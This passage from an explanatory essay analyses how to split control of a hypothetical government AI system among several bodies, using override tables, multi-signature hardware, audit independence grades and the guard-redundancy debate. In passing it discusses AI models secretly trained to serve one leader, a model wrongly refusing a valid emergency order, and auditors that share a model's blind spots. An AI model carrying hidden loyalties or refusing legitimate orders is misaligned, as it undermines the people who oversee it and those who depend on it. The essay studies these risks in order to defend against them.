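- **Algorithms.** Both layers use methods from one NSA-approved set. A large enough quantum computer could break the older methods for exchanging keys in both tunnels. According to NSA's *Capability Packages*, the March 2026 designs for mobile devices and Wi-Fi add quantum-resistant methods as objectives.
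- **The user's device.** In the mobile design, both tunnels end on the same device, so malicious software there could read the data after the device has removed both layers.
- **The operator.** One organization chooses, configures and runs both layers, and its head could order staff to switch both off.
- **The designer.** One NSA official approves every design. The risk assessments are classified, so outsiders can't check how much independence the NSA assumes.

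The program therefore separates suppliers much more than it separates control. That suits its purpose of keeping outsiders from reading secrets, but an approval system also has to restrain the organization that runs it.

### Dividing the agency's three layers

Suppose a new law divides control of the hypothetical agency's system among four bodies:

- A court's technical office holds the hardware module's keys and maintains the roster of officials.
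- The agency runs the serving software.
- An AI company trains the model.
- An inspector appointed by the legislature must sign any change to any layer, along with the body that controls that layer.

The director can no longer replace a layer alone, and replacing all three requires the consent of all four bodies. In the earlier calculation, a 5% chance that the leadership would misuse its control raised the chance of joint failure from 1.07% to about 6%. If each of the four bodies has a 5% chance of going along with the abuse, and they decide independently, the chance that all four do so is about six in a million, and the chance of joint failure falls back to about 1.07%.

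A common superior would undo much of this gain. If there were a 2% chance that a head of state could compel all four bodies, the total would be about 3%. This is why the example uses a court and a legislature instead of four departments of the same government. A ruling party that controls all three branches might still be able to pressure all four bodies.

The law would also have to close some ways around the layers. The court could appoint the other two officials so that the director doesn't control a second approval. Anyone who can make the phone network trust a different key can bypass the module, so changing that setting should require the inspector's signature too. Switching to another AI supplier should also require it, because otherwise the director could replace a model that refuses.

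### Independent providers

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. They worry partly about secret loyalties, where somebody trains a model to serve one person while it appears to serve its owner. They consider leaders of AI projects the most likely source. If a military used several providers, the leader of any one provider could corrupt only part of the military's forces.

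But part of the forces may be enough to seize power, as the 60 troops in Dahomey showed. Suppose each provider has a 5% chance of supplying secretly disloyal systems. If a military uses one provider, there is a 5% chance that all its AI forces are disloyal. If it divides them equally among three independent providers, the chance that at least a third are disloyal rises to 14%, while the chance that at least two-thirds are disloyal falls to 0.7%. Dividing the forces helps if the loyal ones would stop a disloyal third, but raises the risk if they would stand aside.

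Davidson and colleagues also recommend that no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. This second recommendation matters because having several suppliers does little to restrain a buyer who can drop any that refuses, as the comparison of three models showed.

Forethought suggests further protections if a government sets up its own AI project, including a governing board with several stakeholders, mandatory outside audits, and guarantees of access so that no single company controls the whole stack. It also proposes that suspicious AI behavior trigger automatic reports to courts or legislative committees. Those reports would help the inspector in the example, who otherwise sees only the changes that somebody submits for signature.

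### Hardware updates that need several signatures

The hardware module could enforce part of this division. Its maker would build in verification keys for several bodies, and the module would install new internal software only if enough of those bodies had signed the software's fingerprint. Even an administrator with full access to the agency's servers could not make the module install software without those signatures. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI developers' security should hold even against senior executives, and this signature rule would apply that idea to the hardware.

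The cryptography is well established, but there appears to be no public example of a government AI system that protects an approval rule this way. Deciding how many signatures to require is harder. Suppose three bodies hold keys, and each has a 5% chance of signing a harmful update and a 5% chance of delaying an urgent repair. If they act independently and the module requires two signatures, 0.7% of harmful updates get through and 0.7% of urgent repairs are delayed. Requiring all three signatures cuts the share of harmful updates that get through to about 0.01%, but raises the share of urgent repairs delayed to 14%.

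The signers also have to understand what they sign. If all three rely on the manufacturer's description of an update, one false description can deceive them all, as one altered screen deceived the signers at Bybit. Each body would need engineers who can read the source code and reproduce the fingerprint. The manufacturer remains a shared cause of failure, because it could build a module with a hidden way to skip the signature check.

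### Grading independence

The inspector in the example is useful only if the agency can't control or mislead them. Official guidance is often vague about this. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, point out that Britain's 2026 guidance on public-sector AI calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't define how independent they must be. They propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on three questions. The table shows the grades for two of them.

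| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | Who could have falsified the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited body reviews itself | The AI system, which supplies its own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | The AI's provider or host, which controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organization that the audited body pays | Only somebody who acted before the record was committed to a log that outsiders witness |
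| 3 | An auditor that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Nobody, provided that the secure hardware producing the records is sound |

The remaining question is what technology the auditor shares with the audited system, including the AI model, its training data, its tools and the computers it runs on. An auditor that uses the same model scores 0, while a person who repeats the check without AI scores 3.

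An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades for control, technology and evidence. Suppose the agency's own inspection team reviews the system with the help of the same AI model and reads logs that the agency keeps. It gets 1 for control, 0 for technology and 1 for evidence, so the overall grade is 0. Bringing in the legislature's inspector raises the control grade to 3, but the overall grade stays at 0 if the inspector uses the same model. If people do the checking instead of the model, the overall grade rises to 1, and the agency's control of the logs becomes the weakest point.

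Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt the beta-factor model to estimate what a weak audit would miss. Their example is a conventional internal audit that uses a human team, a second AI from the same model family, and the provider's logs. They assume that 90% of the second AI's misses have a cause it shares with the first, and that the team reports a fault 60% of the time. Under these assumptions, the audit finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. In half of the fault classes it finds none, whatever values those two assumptions take. These results come from a model, so they show how quickly shared weaknesses can undermine an audit, not how well real audits perform.

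Adding more AI auditors may not help much. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes. Their own model leaves out the overlap caused by hard cases.

Genuine evidence can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe records collected from 3,413 public web addresses, 82 of which the collectors had to exclude because their tool might have read only part of the content. A signature on such a record would prove that nobody had altered it, but a reader could still mistake it for the whole page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to list what it covers and what it leaves out. The agency's gate could keep a perfect log of every order it received, and the log would still omit any order sent through another program.

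An auditor appointed and paid by another department could get a control grade of 3 even if both departments answer to the same president, so an agency that used the scale would need to trace each body's chain of command to the top. Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume that the people in charge don't collude in ways the grades fail to capture.

### When more guards give less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarizes Sagan's three reasons:

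- **Common-cause failure.** New guards are seldom fully independent of the existing ones. Each new guard could also be an insider who helps the attackers.
- **Shirking.** People check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. Norman suspects this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft in 2004, apparently after somebody installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft.
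- **Overcompensation.** People who feel safer take more risks, as when drivers with seat belts go faster.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a calculation in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, each one's effectiveness falls to zero.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how one models the loss. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, a large force never becomes useless, and with a multiplier of 0.95 it becomes almost perfectly effective. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

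| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 | Each multiplies effectiveness by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 99.8% |

Bunn found the multiplying version more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think the guards have become useless. He added that a larger force might make each guard more effective, because guards are more likely to fight than run away when they expect to win. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, which limits what one insider can do. Against three attackers, one traitor could be disastrous in a force of five but probably not in a force of 20.

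Bunn did not dismiss the warning, and added that hurried expansion can leave guards overworked and poorly screened. Sagan had not recommended against hiring more guards. They disagreed mainly about the size of the effects, and neither had data on it.

Later theoretical work supports parts of Sagan's argument. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The extra guards could make the system less secure because of common-cause failure, and shirking made that effect worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. *Redundancy and Reliability* uses a short economic model and also finds that shirking can make a larger team less reliable. This doesn't always happen, because nobody cuts back very far if a small reduction in effort saves each member a lot of work.

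In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded discussion at Stanford, Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had made them both realize how little good empirical work existed on insiders. Bunn had suggested using mock attacks to measure how guard forces of different sizes perform. He wanted outsiders to design the attacks because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirk. The agency could test its approval system the same way, with fake orders that its officials don't expect.

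Shirking matters mainly for the people around the layers, because adding another layer doesn't make code less thorough. An official may sign quickly because two colleagues, an inspector and three technical safeguards are also there to catch problems. Requiring each official to write a reason before seeing anyone else's would make this harder.

Overcompensation could affect the agency even if it did not affect Ghaffarzadegan's simulated guards. Going from one layer to three cuts the chance that an improper order succeeds from 10% to 1.07%. Suppose the director then decides the system is safe enough to control phone service in ten provinces instead of one, and improper orders become ten times as common. The expected number of wrongful shutdowns would be about 7% higher than with one layer and one province.

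### Wrongful blocking and emergency overrides

Every added layer can also block a valid order. If each of the three layers wrongly blocks 2% of valid orders, independently of the others, the stack blocks 5.9% of them (1 − 0.98³). If the layers always blocked the same valid orders, the figure would be 2%. Layers that make different mistakes protect better against improper orders, but they also block more valid ones.

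Most blocks would be mistakes if improper orders are rare. If ten of 1,000 orders were improper, the stack would block nearly all ten, along with about 58 of the 990 valid orders. About 85% of blocks would then be mistakes, so staff could reasonably start to treat a block as a malfunction.

Norman adds a fourth problem to Sagan's three, which is that the most dedicated workers bypass security measures that get in the way of their jobs. They prop open locked doors with wastebaskets and write down passwords that are too hard to remember. At the agency, a conscientious duty officer might keep a colleague's signing device in a drawer to avoid delays at night, which would let the officer give both approvals alone.

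Forethought accepts that rules on government AI may slow its adoption, and that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition. It favors safeguards that don't greatly reduce what the systems can do, and notes that it is hard to set meaningful limits on a model without making it refuse too much.

Pressure for an override would be strongest after an emergency. Suppose police discover bombs that a phone call will set off, two officials approve shutting down the phone network, and the model wrongly refuses. If people die while engineers look for the fault, the agency will have a good argument for an override that can force the next order through.

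If the director alone holds that override, he can carry out an improper shutdown without touching the three layers or persuading anyone else. The override is a minimal cut set with one member, so the effective threshold is one, no matter how many bodies control the layers. An outsider could also exploit the override by stealing one credential or deceiving one person.

Several bodies could share the override instead. Suppose each body has a 95% chance of being available and approving a valid order, and a 5% chance of approving an improper one. The table shows the results if the bodies act independently and the layers perform as before.

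| Who can override a block | Valid orders still blocked | Improper orders that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.9% | 1.07% |
| One body | 0.3% | 6.0% |
| Any two of three bodies | 0.04% | 1.8% |
| Three bodies, all of which must agree | 0.8% | 1.08% |

An override held by one body removes nearly all the wrongful blocking, but makes improper orders more than five times as likely to succeed. Requiring all three bodies to agree removes most of the wrongful blocking with almost no loss of security. The percentages are invented, and real override holders would be less independent than this example assumes, especially if they all received the same false intelligence report. They would also need to be on call day and night, which costs money and may be hard for a court or legislature to arrange.

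The agency could limit the damage from a bad override by narrowing what the override can do. If the model wrongly refuses, the override could replace only the model's consent and leave the module's signature checks in place. The phone network could also restore service automatically after an hour unless the holders renewed the order. The holders could use that hour to check the facts, although an hour without phones could be long enough to help a coup.
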